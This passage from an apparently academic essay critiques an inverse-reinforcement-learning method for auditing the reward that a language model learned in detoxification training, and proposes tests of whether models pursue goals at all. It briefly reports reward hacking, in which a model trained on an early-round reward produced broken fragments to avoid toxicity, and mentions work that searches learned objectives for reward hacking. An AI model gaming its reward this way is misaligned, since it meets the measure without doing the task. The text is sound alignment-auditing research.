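Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, apply Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning directly to language models. They start with an ordinary model and a version trained by reinforcement learning to produce less toxic text, and give both the same prompts. Each pair of answers counts as a choice in which the trained version's text, o⁺, is preferred to the ordinary model's text, o⁻. The reward of a text is a weighted sum of its features, θ·φ(o), where the features φ come from the language model's own internal representation. The likelihood of a single preference is

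P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻ | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α θ·[φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)])).

This is the Boltzmann rule for two options, with α in place of β. Bou and colleagues fix α and give the weights a Gaussian prior centred on zero. They approximate the posterior by a separate Gaussian for each weight, ignoring correlations between weights. The data arrive in five rounds, and each round's posterior becomes the prior for the next.

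The inferred reward picked out the less toxic model's text in 75 per cent of pairs with Llama-3.2-1B and in 77 per cent with the larger Llama-3.1-8B. When the ordinary 1B model was trained on the reward from the first round, it avoided toxic words by producing broken fragments such as "Edit. And". Rewards from later rounds gave fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the original training signal did. The variance of the inferred reward also distinguished clean texts from those with irrelevant marker words inserted, much better than a toxicity classifier could.

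Bou and colleagues treat a narrower posterior as the main sign of success. They measure its volume by the log determinant of its covariance, which was −196 after a single round of inference and −897 after the sequential procedure. Accuracy was almost unchanged, at 76.0 and 75.2 per cent. They conclude that the procedure makes the reward more identifiable.

But this posterior would narrow whether or not the preferences made sense. At the best fit, the precision of each weight (one divided by its variance) is

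prior precision + Σ α² × average of s(1 − s) × (difference in that feature)²,

where the sum runs over the pairs and s is the predicted probability of the recorded preference. No term can be negative, so each new pair narrows the posterior or leaves it alone. If a coin decided which text in each pair counted as preferred, the posterior would still narrow, around a reward of zero for everything. Bou and colleagues treat a widening posterior as a warning of conflicting data, but in this model only an error in the fitting could produce one. Dividing the data into rounds should not matter either, since exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior for the same data in any number of rounds.

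The paper also reports a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of a text's reward and its distance from the training data, and takes this as a sign that the method recognises unfamiliar texts. In a linear model, however, both quantities grow with the squares of the text's feature values, so a high correlation is expected.

Like any posterior over rewards, this one concerns which reward the model pursues, not whether it pursues one. That is reasonable here because Bou and colleagues trained the model themselves on a known reward. But they treat each answer as a single choice with no later consequences, which makes it especially hard to distinguish a goal from a mere tendency to produce certain texts. In this setting, any language model is exactly Boltzmann-rational, with β = 1, for a reward equal to the log probability it gives each text, so the two explanations make identical predictions.

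Calculating an evidence ratio would take little extra computation, because the method's fitting procedure already maximises a lower bound on the log evidence. An observer could compare this bound with the log probability under a fair coin, which is ln(1/2) for each pair. A high ratio would show that the two models' texts differ consistently, but not that either model has a goal, since two devices with different habits would also produce a high ratio. *IR$^3$* (2026) also assumes that a language model has an objective. It reconstructs the objective that the model learned in training and searches it for signs of reward hacking.

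### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have calculated the evidence for a goal-seeking explanation of a language model's behaviour relative to a goal-free one. The definitions that Levine called for in September 2026 would also have to allow researchers to detect the absence of a goal.

Some recent work compares models of how language models choose, which is part of what such a study would need. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) examines how groups of language models settle on shared conventions. It compares fictitious play, in which an agent responds to what it expects others to do, with reinforcement learning, in which an agent favours what has worked before. The paper scores each account by the log probability it gives to the language models' actual choices. This resembles the comparison of plans with habits in animals, but both accounts assume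 that the agent is trying to coordinate.

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) compares several models of choice by how well they predict decisions that were not used to fit them. It also found that copies of one language model given the same prompt behaved almost identically, and that the broad priors that worked for people gave unstable group-level estimates for these copies. A hundred runs of the same model therefore can't substitute for a hundred people, because an observer who learns a reward prior from them is mostly learning about a single system.

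The maze runs of GPT-OSS-20B would be suitable data for a first attempt. One goal-free alternative could react only to the cells around the agent, like the devices that Orseau and colleagues used. A stronger alternative would move straight towards the goal symbol and turn when it met a wall. In open grids, this rule would predict the same moves as a planner, so the perfect accuracy at density 0 could not distinguish the two. Mazes in which the shortest route first leads away from the goal would be useful for telling them apart.
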